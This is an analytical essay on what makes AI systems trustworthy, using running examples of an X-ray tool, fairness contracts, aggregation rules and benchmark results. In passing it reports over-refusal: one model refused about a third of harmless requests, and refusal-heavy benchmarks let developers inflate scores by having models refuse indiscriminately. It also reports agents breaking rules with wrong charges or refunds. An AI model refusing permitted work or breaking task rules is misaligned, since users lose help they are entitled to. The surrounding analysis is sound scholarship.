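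It is less clear that a history of success can produce an obligation to be fair. If hospitals had bought and kept X-ray tools for twenty years even though the tools missed more tumours in women than in men, equal detection would not be part of the reason they kept them. The first system of a new type has no history, so its obligations can come only from its designer.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, grants that functions can generate obligations for machines, but doubts that the account works much beyond diagnostic tools. A cancer detector has a representational function, which means that its job is to get the facts right. Many systems survive for other reasons. YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching and so earns advertising revenue, and researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. This leaves Simion and Kelp with two options:

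- If every etiological function counts, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as it does everything that keeping people watching requires.
- If only representational functions count, the recommender is no longer trustworthy, which Carter considers correct. But neither is AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs, because its function is to be useful.

This is a serious problem for the account. One repair would be to count only benefits to the people who depend on a system. That would include the benefits of knives to the people who cut with them and of AlphaCode to programmers, but exclude YouTube's advertising revenue. But somebody would then have to decide whose benefit counts. The X-ray tool may stay in use because it saves the hospital money, because it finds tumours, or because an insurer likes its scores. We can't determine from its history which of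 these ought to matter.

### Reliable at what?

Other philosophers concede that trust between people involves goodwill or obligations, and propose a separate notion of trust for AI. Both notions require reliability and something more, and both offer people a kind of guarantee when they are at risk. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. These philosophers start from the term's purpose, which in their view is to name the demands in the EU guidelines that go beyond performance. They don't apply the term to lifts and thermostats, which are less autonomous and less opaque than AI.

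One example is software that detects skin cancer. Some systems match doctors in tests, but some perform significantly worse on dark skin. A sceptic can reply that such a system is simply unreliable for patients with dark skin, and that a good average hid this.

Suppose the X-ray tool finds 99% of tumours in men and 92% in women. It meets the 90% detection contract for each group, so it is reliable for both, but the seven-point gap breaks the fairness contract, which allows at most five percentage points. This failure is harder to describe as unreliability, but the sceptic can still say that the tool is unreliable at keeping the gap small. The same reply works for any requirement that an engineer can measure.

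Norms determine what the machine has to be reliable at, so the sceptic is right that they don't add an ingredient like goodwill to it. Once everybody agrees on that, calling the machine "trustworthy" or "reliable at keeping the contracts it ought to keep" is a choice of words, though the longer phrase reminds people to ask which contracts those are.

Neither phrase covers redress. The hospital must answer the complaint of the patient whose tumour was missed, and making the software more reliable won't do that. If the sceptics' only point is that someone must remain answerable, their opponents can agree and still use the word "trustworthy".

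If a future system did have intentions and concern for people, the second premise would be false even on the sceptics' own definition. Testing how well a system detects tumours can't show whether it has such traits, because that is a question about its mind.

### Systems that help decide who qualifies

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock seek an account of trustworthiness that does not require full moral agency and does not apply to every tool. They regard an AI system as a complex system within a larger institution. In their view, a system can be trustworthy or untrustworthy only if it informs decisions about whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment. Such a system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both.

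A credit-scoring system clearly falls under this account. The X-ray tool does too if the hospital uses its scores to decide who sees a specialist first. A tool that only measures tumour diameter may not, although a wrong measurement can do just as much harm.

There is a reason for the restriction, because people who need a loan or an operation have a special interest in fair treatment. But it excludes cases in which most people would want to use the word "trustworthy". A driverless car doesn't decide whether a pedestrian qualifies for anything, but she still has reason to ask whether it is trustworthy. Purves and colleagues could call the car merely reliable or unreliable, but this wouldn't make the pedestrian any less safe, so this part of the disagreement is about vocabulary.

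The three conditions are more substantial. If two hospitals have identical copies of the X-ray tool but publish different evidence, only one of the copies might be trustworthy. The second condition also depends on a prior judgment about which facts are morally important. A hospital that gives priority to younger patients will make that judgment differently from one that treats the sickest first.

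### A word for everything good

In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) examined roughly 100 guidelines from companies, governments and research institutions. The guidelines connected trustworthiness with transparency, safety, privacy and auditing, but also with economic growth and women's economic empowerment. No single principle was connected with trustworthiness in all of them. Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthiness" is in danger of becoming an umbrella term for things people consider good, and a buzzword that researchers can't apply.

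The lack of a common principle is weak evidence by itself. Some of the documents barely discuss trust, and guidelines for hospitals should differ from guidelines for advertisers. Reinhardt makes a stronger complaint, that most guidelines list good things without considering that they can conflict. For example, a hospital can't make a patient's images public for transparency and also keep them private. The NIST framework, which appeared six months later, does discuss such conflicts, so the complaint doesn't apply to every list.

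Reinhardt also observes that most guidelines treat citizens' trust in AI as a means to an end, needed so that society can enjoy AI's benefits. The guidelines concentrate on what organisations can do to gain trust, and contain little about the people who have to grant it and may later withdraw it. This matters for who should write the norms, because an organisation that wants people to adopt AI has a reason to choose requirements that reassure them, and these may not be the ones that protect them best.

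We can test whether the term is empty by asking what it excludes. A reasonable rule would include a requirement only if a system that fails it lets down someone who depends on the system. Equal detection rates for women and men qualify for the X-ray tool, since women depend on it as much as men do. Economic growth is good, but it doesn't qualify, because raising national income gives a patient no more reason to trust a tool.

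Energy use is a borderline case. A tool that wastes electricity may harm people who have never heard of it, but the waste hardly breaches anyone's trust. Whether we call the tool "untrustworthy" or "bad for the environment" is only a choice of terms, as long as someone still measures its electricity use.

### Acceptable risk

When legislators use the word, companies have to act on it. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) argue that the EU chose to understand trustworthiness as the acceptability of an AI system's risks. In a 2020 white paper, the European Commission called lack of trust a main factor holding back the use of AI. Its 2021 proposal for the AI Act prohibited uses whose risks the Commission considered unacceptable, and required high-risk systems to be assessed before they reached the market, in order to ensure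 "a high level of trustworthiness". Laux and colleagues consider this concept of trust simplistic and think the EU is overselling its regulatory ambition.

The risk from using a tool can be acceptable without the tool being trustworthy. Suppose a hospital's radiologists can examine 10,000 people a year, of whom 100 have a tumour, and they find 95 of the tumours. With the X-ray tool, the hospital can examine 20,000 people, of whom 200 have a tumour, but it finds only 90% of the tumours, or 180. A regulator could reasonably accept the risk, since the hospital now finds 85 more tumours a year. But a patient with a tumour who would have been examined even without the tool now faces a 10% chance that the hospital misses it, instead of 5%. She may well ask what the hospital owes her, which can't be determined from the total number of tumours found.

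An app that recommends films could also fall short of every promise its maker has made about it and still pose an acceptable risk, because so little depends on it.

Somebody also has to decide which risks are acceptable. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues object that the proposed Act left this decision to developers, which would let them determine what counts as trustworthy. They would prefer the public to take part. Both the patient who loses from the hospital's change and the patient who gains could then have a say.

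In the preprint of the article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) also draw on a review of research on trust in public-sector AI to warn that people's trust in AI may not match its trustworthiness. This research is relevant to whether the AI Act will lead citizens to trust AI, but it is weaker evidence against the Act's standard of trustworthiness, because a system can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts it. The final Act promotes trustworthy AI but, as *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out, sets no explicit policy goal concerning human trust. This may be for the best, since advertising could achieve such a goal without making AI more trustworthy.

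*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* offers a more favourable reading, in which the Act assigns proxies of trustworthiness based on risk. One proxy is the CE marking, which indicates that a high-risk system conforms to the Act. Authorities oversee the certification. A patient can't test the X-ray tool herself, so she needs a sign that somebody competent has assessed it. On this reading, legislators use acceptable risk as evidence of trustworthiness without confusing the two.

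Researchers could partly test how good the evidence is by asking patients which error rates they would accept and comparing the answers with the error rates of certified tools for each group of patients. A close match would support the favourable reading. But if patients and hospitals wanted different error rates, the comparison wouldn't show whose view should prevail.

### One assistant in two countries

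Deciding whose norms count is most difficult when a system is launched in another country. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a company whose assistant answers general knowledge questions, including some about history. The chief executive decides to launch it in a second, politically more sensitive country, where the rules restrict acceptable language, require censorship of sensitive political and historical topics, and demand measures against socio-cultural bias.

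The engineers deploy a second copy. They train its language model further on regional data, add content moderation, and introduce a new "user safety" contract. The chief executive and the lawyers call the result just another version, because it runs on the same infrastructure. The engineers say it is a different system, and Ferrario suggests there may be metaphysical grounds for their view.

Under his criterion, the new contract is enough to make the two assistants different systems.

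A harder case arises if the company ships an exact copy to the second country and changes neither the software nor the contracts. If the company's documents determine the profile, there is still one system. If the second country's norms determine it, the copy becomes a different system on arrival and breaks its contracts from the first day. Designers typically write the contracts, which supports using the documents. But Ferrario (2026) writes that artifacts with the same techno-function may differ in identity if they operate in social contexts with different norms, which supports using the country's norms. The documents are easier to check, but relying on them lets the company decide how many systems it has by choosing what to write down.

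Ferrario also limits the criterion to societies with comparable standards for trustworthiness. He probably means only that their contracts must be equally detailed, since he introduces the limit while discussing how detailed contracts are. On that reading, the criterion applies and there are two assistants. If he means instead that their norms must be similar, the criterion doesn't apply to the cases where norms differ most.

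Whether the changed assistant is trustworthy in the second country depends on the account. Ferrario follows Hawley in holding that commitments need not be moral, so an assistant that dependably suppresses forbidden topics can be trustworthy there. Jacovi and colleagues would call it trustworthy with respect to the censorship contract. Floridi requires a public agreement, which people can hardly reach if their government censors political discussion. The account from Purves and colleagues may not apply, since the assistant doesn't help anyone decide who qualifies for a treatment.

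Smart, Hall and Boniface (2022), in *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness*, explain why such cases seem to have no single answer. They imagine a terrorist who trusts a driverless car to drive into a crowd. If the car takes him to the police station instead, it seems trustworthy to the pedestrians but not to him. The assistant likewise seems trustworthy to the censor but not to a student who wants to know about a massacre that the censor forbids it to discuss.

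Smart and colleagues prefer a standard that doesn't depend on whose side one takes. In their view, a system is trustworthy if it minimises the errors in what people expect of it, and trustworthy in an absolute sense if it gives everyone's errors equal weight. By this standard, it matters a great deal how the assistant censors. The student knows to look elsewhere if it tells her that local law prevents an answer, but not if it gives her a false account of the massacre. This distinction is valuable, but accurate expectations are not enough, because an X-ray tool whose maker openly announced that it ignores tumours in women would not mislead anyone either.

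Censorship can also conflict with the assistant's task. Suppose a contract requires relevant answers to 95% of questions, and 60 of every 1,000 questions concern forbidden topics. An assistant that refuses all 60 can answer at most 94%. The engineers can rewrite the contract to count only permitted questions. The assistant may then reach the same trustworthiness level as the uncensored original, and someone who compares only the levels won't notice that it answers fewer questions.

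The assistant is trustworthy with respect to the censor's contract, but the student's trust in it on historical questions would be misplaced. For anyone who accepts both statements, whether to call the assistant "trustworthy" without qualification is only a choice of words. Whether a company should agree to the censor's contract is a moral question that the definition of trustworthiness doesn't answer.

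### A framework under revision

Norms can also change while a system stays the same. In a notice on the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), NIST reports that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, the framework's overview page still described the revision as in progress.

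The instruction, as NIST reports it, doesn't mention fairness or bias, so the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed" may survive. Suppose it doesn't, and that an American hospital had adopted its fairness contract only because of the framework. The hospital's X-ray tool finds 96% of tumours in men and 86% in women, so it breaks the contract. If the hospital now deletes the contract, the tool meets every contract left in its profile, although it finds no more tumours than before. By Ferrario's criterion it is also a different system, because its profile has changed. For Jacovi and colleagues, it is as untrustworthy to the fairness contract as before, even though the hospital no longer requires it to meet that contract.

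The framework is voluntary, so the hospital doesn't have to delete anything. If it keeps the contract, the tool's profile stays the same whatever NIST publishes. A change in a public document therefore affects a system's identity only if its norms are binding or somebody adopts them.

The framework's history also shows how hard it is to say who is entitled to set the norms. NIST developed the original over 18 months with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government. The White House ordered the revision. People who value broad consultation will prefer the first procedure, while those who think an elected government should make such choices may prefer the second. Under either procedure, the women whose tumours the tool misses may have no say.

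## Whether many capabilities can be combined into one level

Even if everybody agrees on the contracts for the X-ray tool, the hospital will have a separate measurement for each one, such as a detection rate, a gap between women and men, and a drop in performance on noisy images. Ferrario's criterion of identity requires a single trustworthiness level, so the hospital needs an aggregation rule to combine these measurements into one number. Two reasonable rules can rank the same tools in opposite orders.

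### Ferrario's case for a single level

In his 2026 paper on the AI Act, Ferrario argues that regulators should decide whether a system is still the same by looking at its overall capacity to remain worthy of trust. If they checked its contracts one at a time, a small deviation in any of them could set off an unnecessary alert. In his view, a temporary decline in one capability may be tolerable if the others stay high. A lasting decline, or a decline in several capabilities at once, would mean that the system no longer persists and needs a new assessment.

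Suppose the hospital tests five contracts every month, and each test has a 5% probability of failing by chance even when the tool meets the contract. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 23% in any month and 95% over a year. A vendor who had to repeat the whole assessment after every alarm would do so needlessly almost every year.

A simpler remedy, however, is for the hospital to react only when the same contract fails two months in a row. The chance of a false alarm over a year then falls to about 12%, and the hospital still judges each contract separately. False alarms are therefore a weak reason to merge the contracts, since better statistics can reduce them.

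Ferrario also appeals to other regulated products, such as cars, which receive "roadworthiness" certificates that condense many safety checks into a single judgment. His example is the star rating of Euro NCAP, a European programme that crash-tests new cars. That rating is a precedent for a composite score, but it advises buyers. The periodic inspection that decides whether a car may stay on the road is a precedent for separate minimum requirements, since a car with failing brakes doesn't pass however good its tyres are.

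### Plateaus

Ferrario recommends functions with a few plateaus, like the steps of the toy function for accuracy, so that the level doesn't change with every fluctuation. With two capabilities, such as accuracy and safety, the plateaus become areas on a map, and a regulator should consider a new assessment when the system crosses from one area to another.

Ferrario suggests that a computer could learn the borders between levels with classification and regression trees, a method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is accuracy at least 0.9?" For example, experts could rate a few hundred systems as high, medium or low, and the method would find the questions that best reproduce their ratings. Designers could also write the rules by hand. In either case, Ferrario wants providers to disclose how they derived the function and, if a computer learned it, which data it learned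 from.

A hand-written function for the X-ray tool might give these levels:

| | Gap between women and men of at most 5 points | Gap above 5 and up to 10 points | Gap above 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 90% of tumours | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Finds at least 80% but less than 90% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Finds less than 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under this function, a tool that finds 92% of tumours with a gap of 8 points has the same level as one that finds 85% with a gap of 3 points. A higher detection rate can therefore make up for a larger gap, but no detection rate can make up for a gap above 10 points. Unlike a plain average, a plateau function can include minimum requirements like this one.

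### Three tools and three rules

Suppose the hospital is choosing between three X-ray tools and has scored each from 0 to 1 for accuracy, fairness and robustness. It considers three rules: judge each tool by its average score, judge each by its lowest score, or reject any tool that scores below 0.75 on any of the three properties.

| Tool | Accuracy | Fairness | Robustness | Average | Minimum | Floor of 0.75 |
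|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.817 | 0.60 | Fails |
| B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.807 | 0.80 | Passes |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.817 | 0.75 | Passes |

By the average, A and C tie for first and B is last. By the minimum, B is first and A is last. The floor excludes only A and doesn't rank B and C.

Each rule reflects a judgment about what is acceptable for patients. A hospital that uses the average accepts that A's high accuracy can make up for its poor treatment of one group. If the hospital uses the minimum, only the weakest capability counts, so A's score would stay the same if its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.61. A floor rules out any tool with a capability below a set level but does not rank the tools that pass. The hospital could combine rules by applying the floor and then choosing the tool with the highest average among those that pass, which would be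 C.

The average also depends on the weights. If fairness counts twice as much as each of the other two, the averages become 0.76 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.83 for C.

The ranking also depends on the choice of scale, which is easier to overlook. Suppose every tool finds 90% of tumours in men, and the fairness score is the detection rate for women divided by the rate for men. Tool A finds 54% of tumours in women, and C finds 76.5%. If the hospital instead calculates fairness by subtracting the gap between the two rates from 1, A scores 0.64 and C scores 0.865. Their overall averages become 0.830 and 0.822, which puts A ahead of C although neither tool has changed.

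Real indices involve similar choices. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing language models, puts all its measurements on a scale from 0 to 1. One of them is the correlation between a model's and people's judgments about privacy, which can range from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0 becomes 0.5 on the new scale, so a model gets 0.5 if its judgments are unrelated to people's. To get 0.5 on an accuracy test, a model has to answer half of the questions correctly.

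Averaging is nevertheless common. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) reports that two well-known benchmarks for language models, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, use it. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026), a study of small language models, includes a case much like that of A and C. It compares versions of one model, Gemma-1.1-7B, after pruning, which means removing some of the model's parameters to make it smaller. Two of the versions scored as follows:

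| Version | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured-Wanda | 80.9% | 56.9% | 64.4% | 29.8% | 58.0% |
| 4:8-Wanda | 74.9% | 52.7% | 63.6% | 54.5% | 61.4% |

The second version is worse on three of the four attributes but has the higher average because its fairness score is much better. A company that needs a model for private documents would be misled if it looked only at the last column. Using the minimum instead wouldn't help, because it also favours the second version, so the company needs to see the privacy score.

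### When a user is justified in believing that a tool is trustworthy

In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) asks when a user who can't run thousands of tests before relying on a result, such as a radiologist, is justified in believing that a tool is trustworthy. He separates the tool's actual trustworthiness level, which even designers can only estimate, from the level a user perceives. The perceived level is a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. In his example, a physician is very confident that a fracture-detection tool won't break down, because it has run for months without interruption, but has little confidence in its accuracy, because it recently mislabelled some images. The physician's overall credence depends on both.

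The account, which adapts a theory by the philosopher Weng Hong Tang, has four steps:

1. The designers set a threshold, the lowest actual level at which a system still counts as trustworthy.
2. At any time, each copy of the system has some objective probability of being above the threshold.
3. A credence is vindicated if it equals this probability. If the probability is 0.8, a credence of 0.8 is vindicated and one of 0.95 is too high.
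4. A credence is justified if it results from a reliable way of assessing the system, meaning one that tends to produce credences close to the objective probability.

If a radiologist guesses a credence of 0.8 and happens to be right, her credence is vindicated but not justified. She can do better by using an independent certificate, a record of past failures and her colleagues' experience, if these tend to lead people to roughly the right degree of confidence.

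Ferrario admits that the objective probabilities are generally unknown and mainly useful for theory. Researchers would have to estimate them, for example from how often a system's designers had retrained it and how often it had malfunctioned. They could then give users different amounts of this history and measure whose credences come closest to the estimates.

On this account, someone can also be confident that a tool is trustworthy without knowing how trustworthy it is. If the threshold is 0.80 and a tool stays at 0.82, a credence near 1 that it is trustworthy is correct, even though the tool barely qualifies. Which tools qualify also depends on the aggregation rule. A and C qualify if the average must be at least 0.81, while B and C qualify if the lowest score must be at least 0.75. A radiologist who knows everything about tool A's performance still can't say whether it is "trustworthy"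 without knowing the rule.

### Twelve measurements of AI agents

As an example of how to build a composite score, Ferrario cites Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They study agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. From practice in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control, they derive four dimensions of reliability, and they measure these with twelve metrics:

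| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of steps each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost and time stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
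| | Environment | How much survives when data formats or tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when someone rephrases the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks with 80% stated confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a broken rule |
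| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

All the metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times, find the share p of successful runs, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6² = 0.36 on that task. With three successes, it scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five times scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the metric is meant to be independent of accuracy.

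This separates agents that get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, while another has an even chance on every task, so both are right 50% of the time. The first has an outcome consistency of 1, and a company could avoid giving it the tasks it can't do. With five runs per task, the second would score about 0.2 on average. Its score would approach 0 only with many more runs, so using five makes erratic agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

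Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They give equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources within consistency, and use only the Brier score for predictability, so the Brier score makes up a third of the overall score and outcome consistency a ninth. That balance is debatable for an airline that wants its agent to give every customer the same answer about a refund. The researchers say that other weightings may suit other uses, and that consistent actions may be undesirable in creative work.

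Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because the worst safety failures are rare, and an average hides them. Instead, they treat any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always with the highest severity of 1, scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If its other three dimensions were all 0.80, adding safety to the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, despite the severe violations. The safety score can also hide severe failures, since an agent that breaks minor rules with a severity of 0.25 in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 too.

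This fits poorly with Ferrario's use of the study, because safety is one of the two capabilities in his illustration of plateaus. The two approaches can be reconciled if every plateau above the lowest requires a minimum of safety.

### What the agents did

The researchers tested 15 models, counting GPT-5.2 at two settings as two:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 (medium), GPT-5.2, o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
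- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3 Haiku

Rabanser and colleagues tested the models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent acts as an airline customer service representative and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also rephrased each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the agents how confident they were.

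Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. There were moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, and the three companies' models had similar results. The details are more uneven:

- Outcome consistency was low for all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but to take them in a different order.
- Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, yet many did worse when someone merely rephrased the task.
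- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse for some of the newest models.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.
- Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent.

An overall score would hide most of this. A developer who saw only a small rise in the average wouldn't know that calibration was improving while consistency needed work.

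The researchers acknowledge limits to their evidence. They used two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model to judge safety. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, and companies have released others since, so the results may not describe current models. One objection to the whole project is that separate metrics are pointless because a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at 100% accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks, and that people keep designing harder tasks.

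### Contracts that no system can keep together

Some contracts conflict for purely mathematical reasons. Consider a credit-scoring system that flags applicants who are likely to default, and suppose a bank wants three things to be equal for two groups of applicants:

- precision: the share of flagged applicants who really would default
- the miss rate: the share of defaulters whom the system fails to flag
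- the false positive rate: the share of applicants who would repay but whom the system flags anyway

Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group 1, 50% would default, and in group 2, 20% would. The system has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in both groups, which settles everything else:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged in total | 500 | 200 |
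| Flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100 / 500 = 20% | 40 / 800 = 5% |

An applicant in group 1 who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as one in group 2. The general relation, with b for the share of the group that would default, is

false positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate).

If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different values of b, their false positive rates must differ, unless the precision is 1 and the system never flags anyone by mistake. The bank could lower the false positive rate in group 1 to 5% and keep the precision at 0.8, but the system would then flag only 100 of the 500 defaulters and miss the other 80%.

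*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that several common definitions of group fairness provably cannot all be satisfied at once. No aggregation rule can change this. If the bank averages three fairness scores, the result looks respectable but doesn't show that creditworthy people in group 1 are disadvantaged. The bank has to decide which contract to give up or loosen, and the applicants may disagree with its choice.

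Other conflicts depend on the method. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* examines every pair among fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the measurement of uncertainty, and finds examples of how improving either one can harm the other. The search targeted harmful interactions, so it can't show how often improvements help each other.

Better methods may ease some of these conflicts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes an experiment in which three methods each improved one goal but worsened others. A model built with full knowledge of which variables cause which was best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. However, hospitals and banks rarely have that knowledge in advance, and a different causal method was better on robustness.

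### Do the capabilities rise and fall together?

If systems that are good at one thing were usually good at everything, the choice of rule would make little difference, and a single level would lose little information. Several recent studies test this for language models. Deniz and colleagues ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine attributes. They measure how strongly two attributes are related using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if both rise together in an exact linear relation, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls as the other rises in an exact linear relation.

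Some attributes rise together, such as avoiding false statements and writing secure code, which had a correlation of 0.73. But models that were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, tended to be worse at answering harmless questions (−0.39). Claude-3.5, for example, scored 99.3 out of 100 on safety alignment but refused about a third of harmless requests. Privacy was only weakly correlated with most other attributes. In five of seven model families, the privacy score fell by more than two points from one generation to the next. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 it fell by almost 22 points, while the overall score rose by almost 4.

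The aggregation rule therefore matters for real models too. These are the five with the highest averages:

| Model | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 68.8 (fairness and bias) |
| Gemini 3 | 80.6 | 65.1 (privacy) |
| Gemma4-31B | 80.0 | 69.6 (privacy) |
| Claude-4.5 | 80.0 | 61.6 (adversarial robustness) |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 70.1 (adversarial robustness) |

When the top 20 models are ranked by their lowest score, the model in fifth place moves to first. Deniz and colleagues also tried six sets of weights for different users, such as a hospital or a programmer. Among the top 15 models, 27% of the pairwise rankings reversed between one user and another, and GPT-4o moved by as many as 13 places. With 10,000 random sets of weights, however, models mostly stayed in the same broad tier. An average can separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to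 which of two strong models suits a particular user.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reach a similar result for safety alone. They gave eight safety benchmarks to 192 models and, for the 134 with complete scores, looked for underlying abilities that could explain the differences in scores. One ability explained 47% of the variance, and three, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness. Several benchmarks reward refusals, so a plain average counts strictness several times, and a developer can raise a model's average by making it refuse more requests indiscriminately. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) finds that even HarmBench, one of the eight, is better treated as measuring three separate dimensions: ordinary harmful requests, requests with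 added context, and copyright.

General ability accounts for some of what the attributes share. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found a correlation of 0.69 between capability and overall trustworthiness. Statistically, capability accounts for a little under half of the variation in trustworthiness, so a high composite score may partly reflect a model's general ability.

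Such correlations need large samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tests whether agents recognise safe behaviour and whether they avoid harmful tasks. The rank correlation was −0.64 with seven models, which looked like a clear trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. The correlations from 121 and 134 models are much more reliable evidence, but they concern language models, and the attributes of X-ray tools may be related differently.

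### Uses of a single level

A single level is useful as a warning that something may be wrong. A regulator who oversees copies of the X-ray tool at 200 hospitals can't study every measurement every month, but can look first at the hospitals where the level has dropped. This works if all the hospitals use the same measurements and the same rule for combining them, and if the regulator then examines the separate results to find out what went wrong.

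An unchanged level is less informative. Suppose an update turns tool A into tool C. Fairness rises from 0.60 to 0.85, accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.85, and robustness falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The average is still 0.817, so an alarm based on it stays silent while many more tumours in women come to light and more patients overall get a wrong result. A level can therefore never replace a check of the individual contracts, and a hospital that wants to guarantee a minimum for each capability should state those minimums separately. (Whether the law allows a strength to offset a weakness is another matter.)

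A level also can't settle which tool is best for everyone. A clinic that mostly treats women has good reason to give fairness more weight than a clinic that mostly treats men, so the two may rightly rank tools A and C differently. If a vendor advertises a level of 0.82 without giving the rule used to calculate it, neither clinic can tell what the number means for its patients.

Ferrario's proposal partly addresses this. He wants providers to declare and justify their weights and rules, and his checklist for auditors includes the metrics, acceptance thresholds and known trade-offs as well as the current measurements. With this information, the hospital would notice that A had become C, which it would miss if it had only the level.

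## Whether equal trustworthiness makes two systems the same

Tools A and C have the same average score. If a hospital uses the average as the level of trustworthiness, the tools count as the same system under Ferrario's criterion, provided they also have the same techno-function and contracts. Under a different aggregation rule, they would count as different systems. But some pairs of systems have equal levels under any sensible rule, and people would still count them as two systems.

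### Two machines in one warehouse

*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes two machines that start sorting parcels onto tracks in a warehouse on the same day. They run different deep learning models, cost different amounts to design and maintain, and may differ in accuracy or safety. Ferrario counts them as identical "as sorting robots" if their trustworthiness profiles and overall levels are equal. He adds that the management finds this difficult to accept.

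The management has a good argument. It can switch off one machine while the other runs, and if the two were one thing, that thing would be on and off at the same time. The argument relies on Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x and y are identical, whatever is true of x is true of y. Ferrario mentions the law but notes that using shared properties as a criterion of identity raises puzzles, even when all properties must be shared. Those puzzles are a reason to look for a more practical test, but they don't make it easier to accept one whose results break the law.

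He could answer that a machine sorts nothing while it is off, so its level drops to zero and the two machines stop being identical. But then every machine in the warehouse would cease to exist at the end of the shift. The answer also doesn't help while both machines are running, because they are still in different places.

A better reply is that the machines are identical as sorting robots but not as physical objects. But Ferrario agrees with Lowe that there is only one relation of identity. If the machines are identical as sorting robots, they are then identical without qualification, and the warehouse has only one sorting robot even though the machines are physically separate.

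Ferrario shows that his relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Identity must have these properties, but the relation of having the same birthday has them too, and different people can have the same birthday.

The mathematician Gottlob Frege's treatment of directions suggests a repair. Two parallel lines are two lines, but they have one direction. In the same way, two machines can have one grade of trustworthiness:

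grade of x at t₁ = grade of y at t₂

if and only if x and y meet Ferrario's three conditions at those times. This keeps his conditions and gives up only the claim that the machines themselves are identical. Switching one off is no longer a problem, because the grade is not the thing that goes on and off.

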